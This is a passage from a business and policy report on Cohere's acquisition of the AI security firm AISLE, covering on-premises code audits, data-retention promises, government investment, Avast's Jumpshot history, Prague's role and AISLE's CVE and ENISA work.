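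Curl's maintainers have no time to judge hundreds of extra reports for an experiment, but Cohere could run a simpler version without them. The 24 flaws repaired in October are now public, and curl's records list the versions each one affects. Cohere could run AISLE's system on the September version of curl, once with Command A+ and once with a leading model from another developer, and count how many of the 24 flaws each run finds. Command A+ came out in May, so its training data cannot include those flaws. The other model would also have to date from before 14 October, and neither could have internet access, since the fixes are easy to look up.

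This test would be unfair to AISLE's competitors, because AISLE's system found 18 of the 24 flaws. It might also favour whichever model AISLE was using at the time. It would still show roughly how much worse AISLE's system performs on Command, and Cohere already has everything it needs to do the test.

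## Whether defenders need AI that runs under their own control

Cohere lets customers run the whole system on their own machines, and its sales argument depends on some of them accepting weaker results from its models in exchange. A bank or ministry that has an outside AI provider check its software must send the provider its source code. The provider's computers then produce a list of unfixed flaws, and anyone who stole that list would know where to attack.

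Ivan Zhang made this case on X when Cohere announced the deal, BetaKit reported. He wrote that many defenders have to choose between securing their systems and exposing their intellectual property and telemetry (records of how their systems operate) to a provider that does "zero data-retention" only "performatively". He was accusing providers of promising, only for show, not to keep a customer's requests or the model's answers after processing them. He named no provider and gave no evidence in the passage BetaKit quoted.

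The new risk depends on where the code is already stored. A company that connects Codex Security to its GitHub repository already keeps its code on another company's servers, so its main new exposure is the list of flaws. A ministry that has always kept its code on its own premises would expose both the code and the list of flaws.

### Gomez's argument about dependence

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, worries more about losing access. In *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026), he said that relying on one central supplier is a "structural risk" because the supplier can revoke access and shut services down. He spoke less than two weeks after Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on the US government's orders.

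Besides customers abroad, that order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic staff, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it as a letter to Anthropic's chief executive. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared, so customers who lost the models could not read the government's reasons.

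The episode supports Gomez's general point, but it matters less for code audits than for some other security work. By August Anthropic was running customers' scans on Mythos 5, so the interruption did not last. A bank can usually postpone a code audit for a few weeks, but it can't do without intrusion detection, which Cohere also hopes to improve with AISLE's technology.

Gomez also accepts that most countries can't own every part of an AI system. He wants democracies to share the work with partners and concentrate their money on a few "champions". Cohere would be an obvious candidate, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. The United States and China hold about 90% of the world's computing power, according to the Epoch AI data Nolan cites. A model on a ministry's own server would keep running after an order like the one in June, but the ministry might still need American chips when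 it replaced the server.

### Where the system can run

Cohere's *Deployment Options* lists four arrangements for its models: Cohere's own platform, large cloud companies' AI services, a private section of a cloud, and the customer's own premises, which may be air-gapped. Cohere also offers Model Vault, which gives each customer separate machines that Cohere manages. Neither Cohere nor AISLE appears to have published equivalent terms for AISLE's system, so the table applies the terms for Cohere's models to a code audit. "Flaw data" means records of known vulnerabilities that a security system uses.

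| Where it runs | Who could see the code | Who could cut off access | How models and flaw data are updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere's platform or a cloud company's AI service | The company hosting the model, during processing | The host | The host does it |
| Model Vault, standard | In principle, Cohere and the cloud operator | Either of them | Cohere does it |
| Model Vault, encrypted | Only the customer | Cohere or the cloud operator | Cohere does it |
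| Private cloud | The customer and, in principle, the cloud operator | The cloud operator | The customer installs new versions |
| Own premises, connected | The customer | Nobody immediately, though Cohere could stop updates | The customer installs new versions and downloads flaw data |
| Own premises, air-gapped | The customer | Nobody immediately, though Cohere could stop updates | Staff carry both in on a disk |

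A government with authority over a host can also order it to cut a customer off.

The standard vault relies partly on the kind of promise Zhang criticised. Cohere's *Model Vault Overview* describes zero data retention as the default setting. In the encrypted version, the model runs in a sealed part of the hardware where, according to Cohere's *Encrypted Vault Overview*, neither Cohere nor the cloud operator can read the data. Before sending anything, a program on the customer's side checks which code is running there and refuses to connect if the check fails.

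However, encryption does not prevent a shutdown. Encrypted vaults are available only in the United States so far, with the European Union and Canada to follow. A European bank that wants this protection today would have to host its audit in the United States, where an order like the one in June could affect it.

Model Vault also runs open models from other developers, including DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, so Cohere could already let AISLE's customers choose between models, at least among open ones.

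A customer that deploys on its own premises does most of the work. According to Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview*, the customer buys the graphics processors and servers and, with guidance from Cohere, makes sure the hardware and drivers are compatible. Cohere describes the protection in a private cloud as "somewhat less rigorous" than on-premises. Cohere's *Private deployments* promises that the company has "zero access" to the data a customer processes and estimates that setup usually takes less than a day.

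Gomez told Nolan that Cohere cannot access disconnected installations remotely or revoke the service. The open licence of Command A+ lets a customer keep using that model indefinitely, but AISLE's system is a commercial product, and a customer whose contract expired could lose the right to use it even if the software still worked.

### An air-gapped audit, step by step

Suppose a ministry wants to audit the program that pays out its pensions. The details are invented, but the audit follows the sequence AISLE has described.

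1. The ministry buys a server with graphics processors. Cohere supplies the model and AISLE's system, and staff confirm that the files are the ones Cohere issued before carrying them into the closed network.
2. Staff copy in the source code, the open-source libraries it uses and the tools needed to build it. Without those tools, the system could read the program but not run it to test a suspected flaw.
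3. The system selects code, proposes flaws and discards false alarms. It reports 40 flaws, 30 in the ministry's own code and 10 in the libraries.
4. The ministry's programmers check the 30 flaws in their own code, review the suggested patches and install the ones that work. Nothing about these flaws leaves the building.
5. The other 10 belong to outside projects. The ministry can report them to the maintainers, which means letting the information out, or write private patches and reapply them every time a new version of a library arrives.

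The ministry keeps its code and its own flaws secret, but it pays for this in several ways.

The ministry has to wait for better models. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, for example, scored well above Mythos 5.1 on the CVE Rediscovery test. A hosted customer can get such an improvement as soon as the provider changes the model, while the ministry needs a new disk and a new round of checks. Flaw data also goes out of date. If staff bring in new records on the first of each month, they won't learn about the 24 curl vulnerabilities published on 14 October until 1 November, 18 days later. One advantage of waiting is that the model's behaviour can't change without the ministry's knowledge.

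The ministry can use only the computing power it has bought. Suppose its code fills 35,000 files, and the system sends each file to the model eight times, for ten seconds each time, for a total of 2.8 million seconds of work. A server that handles 16 requests at once needs about two days, while a hosted service that handles 200 at once needs about four hours. Five full runs would give a weak model a better chance of finding difficult flaws, but they would occupy the ministry's server for ten days.

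The ministry also gets less help from AISLE's specialists. Curl's founder gave them much of the credit for AISLE's results on that project. On a closed network, they could help only with permission to enter the building and see the code. A ministry without its own security experts might end up with a list of findings that nobody there can judge.

### What hosted providers can offer

A hosted model may find more vulnerabilities than one that defenders run themselves. Goldman (2026) wrote in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* that Cohere has struggled to keep pace with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. She also cited Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, who argues that countries other than the United States and China depend on the best foreign defensive technology to stay safe from AI-powered threats.

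The ministry therefore has to weigh secrecy against the flaws a weaker tool would miss. A stolen list of flaws loses most of its value once the ministry has repaired them, perhaps within weeks. A flaw that the private tool missed can stay in the program for years, and an attacker with a stronger model may find it. Stolen source code is a more lasting problem, since attackers can keep searching it. A private audit therefore best suits an organisation whose code is secret and whose staff are skilled enough to make up for some of the gap between the tools. The ministry could have a hosted model check the open-source libraries, whose code is already public, and keep only its own code in-house.

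Providers have also partly answered Zhang. OpenAI promises eligible customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* that it will not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing, and that its staff can't review them. It also doesn't train on business customers' data unless they agree. Customers can write these commitments into a contract, although the model still has to process their code on OpenAI's computers.

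OpenAI's existing checks on zero-retention accounts look at each request separately, so they can miss misuse that becomes apparent only across many requests. The company is previewing a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for dangerous patterns without showing the content to staff. CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* links the preview to the wider problem that AI systems are harder to monitor when they work for longer periods and interact with outside systems.

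Zhang's complaint has more force for the strongest security tools. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the terms of its programme for vetted defenders as of June 2026, excluded zero data retention by default. By August OpenAI had renamed the programme Daybreak, but it still listed retention among the programme's limitations. A defender accepted into the programme therefore has to arrange zero data retention separately. OpenAI can defend this policy, because a model that helps with attacks needs closer supervision than one that drafts letters, but a ministry may still find it unacceptable.

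The same terms bar members from passing their access on to outside customers, so Cohere would need a different agreement to build OpenAI's restricted models into AISLE's product.

An organisation can also keep control without buying from Cohere, by running a public system such as OpenAnt with an open-weight model on its own server. To win that customer, Cohere has to offer better results or support than the free tools.

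### Public money and Schwarz Group

Cohere presents itself as independent of the American AI companies, but it increasingly depends on governments and a few large investors. The biggest public commitment is the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), which sets out a plan to buy shares for up to 1.6 billion Canadian dollars. The government calls this a commercial investment and will pay in stages, with regular reports on Cohere's progress. In return, Cohere has agreed to:

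- create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030;
- commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure there by 2030;
- keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters;
- invest in Canadian research partnerships and create openings for students and graduates;
- continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

Dina (2026) reported in *'Frontier fatalism'* that Cohere would be worth C$35.7 billion if its current funding round raised the full C$7 billion. At that valuation, C$1.6 billion would buy about 4.5% of the company. Cohere declined to say how much investors had already committed, though its finance chief said it was "most of" the target. The government does not appear to have announced any payment yet.

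Canada had supported Cohere before. *Strategic Response Fund*, a statement from Canada's industry department, ISED, records a contribution of up to C$240 million towards a C$725 million computing project in Ontario. Even this project depends on an American supplier, because Cohere's partner there is the cloud company CoreWeave. In August 2025 the government announced a partnership with Cohere in *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). The next month, the state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada and another investor put in $100 million, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025).

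Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, leads Cohere's current funding round. In April it committed €500 million (about $600 million) in "structured financing", according to *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), an announcement from its technology arm, Schwarz Digits. That term can cover loans or special classes of shares, so the sum alone isn't enough to work out how much of Cohere the group will own. A German news report, *KORREKTUR* (2026), had to change its headline in October because the investors' exact shares in the round were not public. Schwarz Group is also a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, so the merger could increase its stake in Cohere.

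Schwarz Group will also be a supplier, as Cohere and Aleph Alpha plan to offer their models on its cloud service, STACKIT. A German customer could buy from a company that Schwarz Group partly owns and run the product on Schwarz Group's computers. This may suit a public authority that wants a European host, but a retailer that competes with Schwarz Group might be reluctant to have its code checked there.

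A foreign ministry might likewise worry about Canada's stake. If Cohere Cyber found a serious flaw in widely used software, Canada's intelligence services might want to know about it before the maintainers did. The published conditions don't give the Canadian government access to customers' code or findings, and a stake of a few percent would not normally give it control of the company. But Canada can pass laws that bind Cohere. When Cohere (2026) signed the merger agreement in September, it promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". A foreign customer would need to know whether those safeguards cover vulnerability findings.

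The June order showed that American providers are not neutral either. A customer outside both countries has to decide which government it would rather depend on, and how much. An air-gapped installation reduces that dependence more than any promise about ownership, because Cohere can't hand over customer code it has never received, though the customer still has to trust the software it installs.

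### Avast and Jumpshot

Customers who let Cohere host their audits also have to trust the people in charge, and Vlček's former company, Avast, has a poor record on handling data. Its antivirus software and browser extensions collected details of the websites people visited, and its subsidiary Jumpshot sold them to other companies from 2014. Avast had promoted some of the same products as protection against online tracking.

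Vlček became Avast's chief executive in July 2019, after years as a senior executive there. In late January 2020, journalists at Motherboard and PCMag published an investigation of the sales. Three days later, Vlček announced on Avast's website that he and the board were ending the data collection and closing Jumpshot immediately. He apologised and wrote that he felt personally responsible. He maintained that both companies had acted within the law.

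The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, disagreed. In February 2024 it alleged that Avast had sold detailed browsing data to more than 100 other companies without adequately informing users or getting their consent, and that buyers could link some of the data back to individuals. Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million but disputed the allegations. The Commission's order, which became final in June 2024, bans the company from selling or licensing browsing data from Avast products for advertising. It also required Avast to delete the data it had given Jumpshot. Vlček was not a party to the case against Avast and Jumpshot.

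Vlček deserves credit for closing the business quickly and completely once the reports appeared. But the sales continued during his first seven months in charge, and he held senior posts while the business grew. Baloo is less responsible, since she joined Avast only in October 2019.

The case is relevant to Cohere Cyber because it also involved a security company with privileged access to its customers' information. There is no public evidence that AISLE has misused anyone's code. A cautious customer could still ask for a contract that forbids Cohere from selling the customer's code and findings or training models on them, and lets an outside auditor check. A customer with an air-gapped installation would need such a contract much less.

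### Whether anyone runs AISLE this way

No customer is publicly known to run AISLE's technology on its own premises or on an air-gapped network. According to Dina, Cohere has about 300 customers, including Bell Canada, Fujitsu and the Canadian banks RBC and TD, but these are customers of the whole company. The customer whose project brought Cohere and AISLE together has not been named, and how it ran the software is not public.

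In October Cohere said it expected the combined technology to improve, among other things, support for private cloud, on-premises and air-gapped use. When the purchase closed in November, it again wrote that organisations increasingly need AI that works in these environments, and it said the same of governments and critical infrastructure operators when it introduced Baloo. Cohere already delivers its language models this way. AISLE's system has more components to move into such environments, including the tools that build and run a customer's program. Cohere does not appear to have published a price, a hardware requirement or a date for an air-gapped version.

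## Prague's role in Cohere Cyber

Cohere has stated its commitment to Prague in a single sentence. In its October announcement, Cohere wrote that it planned a substantial long-term investment that would expand AISLE's existing presence and make the city its "global center for AI cybersecurity and autonomous security systems". When the purchase of AISLE closed in November, Cohere repeated the sentence word for word, still describing the investment as a plan.

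Nichols reported for BetaKit that the deal gives Cohere an office in Prague. BetaKit also placed AISLE's headquarters there, so Cohere is probably taking over those premises. Cohere did not say so in October, nor did it mention AISLE's other base, in San Francisco, or say where the division's managers, product teams and sales staff will work. A "global center" could therefore mean the head office of Cohere Cyber or only its largest engineering site.

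### Prague and Cohere's other European offices

Czech journalists have described Prague's future role more broadly than Cohere has. Brejlová wrote in October that the city was to be the company's European base. The headline of Mareš's interview quotes Vlček as wanting to make Prague a top centre for AI, with no mention of security. Cohere has promised neither, and a European base in Prague is hard to reconcile with its other plans. The group's European headquarters will be in Germany once the merger with Aleph Alpha is complete, according to HCAMag's *Canadian AI developer Cohere to form ‘global AI powerhouse’ through merger*.

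| Location | Role in Cohere | Published commitments |
|---|---|---|
| London | Research, engineering and commercial work | New office of more than 14,000 square feet, with room for up to 100 people, due to be ready in late 2026 |
| Berlin and Heidelberg | Planned European headquarters, Reliant AI's German office and Aleph Alpha | €500 million in financing from Schwarz Group for the German-Canadian venture |
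| Prague | Planned global centre for AI cybersecurity | A "substantial long-term investment", with no sum, date or headcount |

When Cohere (2026) announced its new London office in June, it gave the street address, floor area, capacity and interior design firm, and included statements from the mayor of London and the British minister for AI. The October announcement about AISLE contains no statement from a Czech official. But Cohere had a lease to announce in London, while in Prague it was still negotiating the purchase of AISLE. It could reasonably have waited until the deal closed to settle the details.

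London also matters because Gomez and Phil Blunsom both worked from the UK as of June, according to Cohere, which named Blunsom as chief technology officer. AISLE's October statement gives that title to Ivan Zhang. Fort is joining the teams that develop Cohere's models, but Cohere did not state in October which city he would work from. If the research connecting security with model training is done near Cohere's model developers in London or Toronto, the work in Prague may mainly be building and running AISLE's existing product.

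A serious investment in Prague might cost roughly €50 million over five years, assuming Cohere employed 100 engineers at €100,000 each per year, including taxes and office space. HCAMag equates €500 million with about C$800 million, so Cohere's C$7 billion funding target is worth roughly €4.4 billion, and the Prague team would use about 1% of it. Computing power for training security models could cost far more, but Cohere could buy that anywhere. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle if the funding round succeeds.

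### Vlček's career from Avast to AISLE

Vlček's career helps explain why Cohere's security business is in Prague. He studied mathematics at the Czech Technical University and joined Avast as a programmer in 1995. He rose through its technical and consumer businesses and became chief executive in 2019.

In August 2021 NortonLifeLock, the American company behind Norton antivirus, agreed to buy the Czech company Avast for more than $8 billion in cash and shares. The deal closed in September 2022, and the combined company changed its name to Gen Digital two months later. Norton's chief executive, Vincent Pilette, kept the top job, and Vlček, who had run Avast, became president and second in command.

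Vlček then founded AISLE with Baloo, a former Avast colleague, and Fort, who had also worked at Google Brain and Stability AI, according to Sedlák. The company put its development centre in Prague, where Vlček had spent his career and knew many of the engineers. Cohere acquired the Prague team when it bought AISLE, and moving the team would have risked losing the people Cohere had paid for.

### The supply of engineers and researchers

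Brejlová reported that Vlček praised Prague's strong concentration of technology talent when he announced the closing. He gave no figures. Avast alone once employed well over a thousand people, many of them in the Czech Republic, so Prague has experienced security engineers. Gen Digital and other employers compete for them.

The Czech Technical University is the most obvious source of new recruits. Its AI centre teaches an introductory security course in three versions, according to CTU: a free online course for the public, a six-credit course for its own students, and a professional track that leads to an EU certificate. The centre also advertises a four-year robotics and manufacturing project with 180 experts and dozens of new doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, but those numbers reflect the university's size and are a poor guide to how many security specialists it trains.

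The university's security research is closer to what Cohere needs. Novinky.cz's *V Česku vyvinuli kyberpast na hackery vylepšenou o AI* describes Decor, a system built by doctoral student Muris Sladić and Sebastian Garcia, head of the university's Stratosphere Lab. Decor uses AI to deceive intruders on a network so that defenders can detect, confuse and hold them. This is a different skill from finding flaws in source code, but it would suit Cohere's plan to add threat detection to what AISLE already does.

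Vlček also knows the university's rector, Michal Pěchouček, who was Avast's chief technology officer when Vlček ran the company. Pěchouček became rector on 1 February 2026. He plans to speed up the university's work with industry, according to the *prg.ai newsletter #55*. A joint laboratory or a set of funded doctorates would be an easy first step for Cohere, and would give it a link to Prague that didn't depend on Vlček staying.

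### AISLE's authority to assign CVE numbers

In August 2026, shortly before the sale, AISLE became a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that may assign public identifiers to confirmed vulnerabilities. According to Sedlák, the American organisation MITRE runs the CVE system with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its European counterpart, ENISA. Other numbering authorities include Microsoft, Google and Red Hat.

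AISLE is a "Researcher CNA", a status that lets it number flaws it finds in other people's software. Most large software companies number flaws in their own products, as does the intercom maker 2N Telekomunikace, one of the few other Czech numbering authorities. AISLE works under ENISA, which supervises a group of these authorities.

For the image program with the unchecked title length, the process would run roughly as follows:

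1. AISLE finds the flaw and reports it privately to the maintainers, who confirm it.
2. AISLE checks whether another authority already covers the program. If so, that authority gets the first chance to assign a number. Curl, for example, numbers its own flaws.
3. If nobody else covers it, AISLE reserves a number made up of "CVE", the year and a series of digits.
4. Once the maintainers are ready to publish, AISLE releases a record that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions.

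This saves maintainers of small projects from having to find an authority and apply for a CVE number. It also lets AISLE assign the numbers that it then counts in its advertising. Each CVE record lists the organisation that assigned its number, so outsiders can count AISLE's assignments separately from those made by curl, OpenSSL and others.

### The partnership with ENISA

In September AISLE announced that it would help ENISA secure a new platform for reporting vulnerabilities. The platform is part of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law that sets security requirements for software and other products with digital elements. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to use the platform to report serious security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting.

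Brejlová set out the two main deadlines in *Vlčkův startup Aisle jde do evropské kybernetické infrastruktury*. If the maker of a digital photo frame uses the flawed image program and learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that criminals are exploiting it, the company must send a first report by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a more detailed one by 9 a.m. on Thursday. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These deadlines would not apply if AISLE found the same flaw and nobody was exploiting it.

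The platform would be a very attractive target because it holds details of flaws that criminals are already exploiting and many users have not yet fixed. AISLE's task is to help protect it. Manufacturers send their reports to the authorities through the platform, not to AISLE.

Vlček said the project proved that AISLE could work with fully private AI models on the customer's own site, without sensitive code or data leaving it. This gives Cohere Cyber one publicly known precedent for the private installations it wants to sell. In the remarks Brejlová quoted, Vlček did not name the models or claim that the system was air-gapped. Anthropic and OpenAI do not let customers run their strongest models on their own servers, so AISLE probably used open-weight models or ones it had trained itself. The number of flaws those models found would help show how well AISLE's system works without the best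 commercial models.

### Whether Cohere inherits both functions

Cohere did not mention the numbering authority or the ENISA partnership in its October announcement, and Brejlová's report on the closing does not cover them either. What happens to them depends largely on the legal form of the purchase. If Cohere bought AISLE's shares, AISLE would remain a company and would normally keep its contracts. If Cohere bought only the technology and hired the staff, it would probably need ENISA's consent to take over the work. The Canadian Press noted in October that Cohere had not immediately revealed the deal's structure.

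The numbering authority is the simpler case because the staff, their procedures and the software they examine can stay the same. A change of name and contact details may be enough. If Cohere also wants to number flaws in its own products, such as North, it would probably have to ask for a wider scope, because AISLE's status, as Sedlák described it, covers only third-party software. The CVE programme's public list of authorities will show any change.

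The ENISA work raises a more serious question. Cohere sells software in the EU, so it and its competitors may one day have to report flaws in their products through the platform. A Cohere subsidiary would then be helping to protect a system that holds sensitive information about both. ENISA can limit this conflict by keeping AISLE's staff away from the reports, and running the models on ENISA's premises helps too. ENISA will also have to decide whether it is comfortable with AISLE's new Canadian owner. AISLE already had an American office and American investors when ENISA chose it, so foreign connections alone did not deter the agency.

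### The hopeful view and the sceptical one

Vlček wrote in November that he was especially pleased about what the deal meant for the Czech technology scene. He described the deal as the end of one chapter and the start of another, "with even greater ambitions and much wider possibilities". In October he had argued that joining Cohere would let the team pursue AISLE's original mission of protecting democratic societies from AI-powered cyberattacks on a much larger scale.

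He has an obvious interest in presenting the sale favorably, but his argument has some merit. AISLE's staff now work for a company that trains its own large models, an opportunity few engineers in Prague had before. Some of them may later use that experience to start their own companies, as Vlček and Baloo did when they founded AISLE after a foreign company bought Avast. AISLE also competed with Anthropic and OpenAI, which have far more money, and might have struggled to grow on its own.

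The sceptical case starts with the timing, since AISLE introduced itself to the public in October 2025 and agreed in principle to sell a year later. The Czech press had covered it as a national success. The headline on Mareš's interview quotes Vlček as saying that the founders had not wanted to sell right away, but that the chance would not come again.

The Czech Republic also has less leverage over Cohere than other countries do. In September Cohere reaffirmed its commitment to invest in its "home countries Canada and Germany". Canada has attached conditions to its planned investment, including 1,000 technical jobs by 2030. HCAMag, citing BetaKit, adds that Cohere's intellectual property is to stay in Canada. Cohere made that commitment before it bought AISLE. If it also applies to AISLE's technology, Prague would get the salaries and experience, but the rights to its inventions would go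 to Canada. If Cohere needs to save money, it could cut jobs in Prague without breaking any published promise, which would be harder in Canada.

AISLE was never purely Czech, so the complaint about foreign ownership needs some qualification. But the Czech Republic has lost an independent company whose chief executive could decide what to build in Prague. Vlček now has to persuade Cohere's management of those plans, and its main offices are elsewhere.

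### What Avast's merger suggests about Prague

Avast's merger with NortonLifeLock is the closest precedent, since it involved the same city and chief executive. NortonLifeLock promised that the merged company would have headquarters in both Prague and Tempe, Arizona, but the two companies also expected to save about $280 million a year, partly by cutting jobs. The promise therefore didn't rule out job cuts in Prague, and neither does the phrase "global center".

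Measuring the merger's effect on Prague would require the number of Avast jobs in the city before September 2022 and at several points afterwards. Gen Digital's total workforce is a poor substitute because it also reflects cuts in the United States and the closure of smaller offices. Headcount would also understate the loss if Prague kept its engineers but lost the people who decide on products.

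Even with those numbers, the comparison would have limits. Norton and Avast both sold antivirus software to consumers, so they had many people doing the same work. Cohere had no comparable team of vulnerability researchers, so it has much less reason to cut AISLE's. It is also trying to grow, while NortonLifeLock had promised shareholders savings.

However, AISLE's code review tool does much the same job as cubic's. Cohere may decide it needs only one such tool, and the new London office has room for cubic's team.

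Because AISLE had only about 50 employees, some of them outside Prague, the outcome is more sensitive to individual decisions. If five leave to found another start-up, Cohere loses a tenth of the team, whereas losing five people would have made little difference to Avast. Hiring 50 people would double the team.

Job advertisements should give an early indication of Cohere's plans for Prague. If Cohere recruits only engineers there, Prague will probably be a development office. Openings for product managers, sales directors and people who lead teams in other countries would fit a global centre much better. The number of employees in Prague a year from now will be better evidence, because an advertised job may only replace someone who left or may never be filled.
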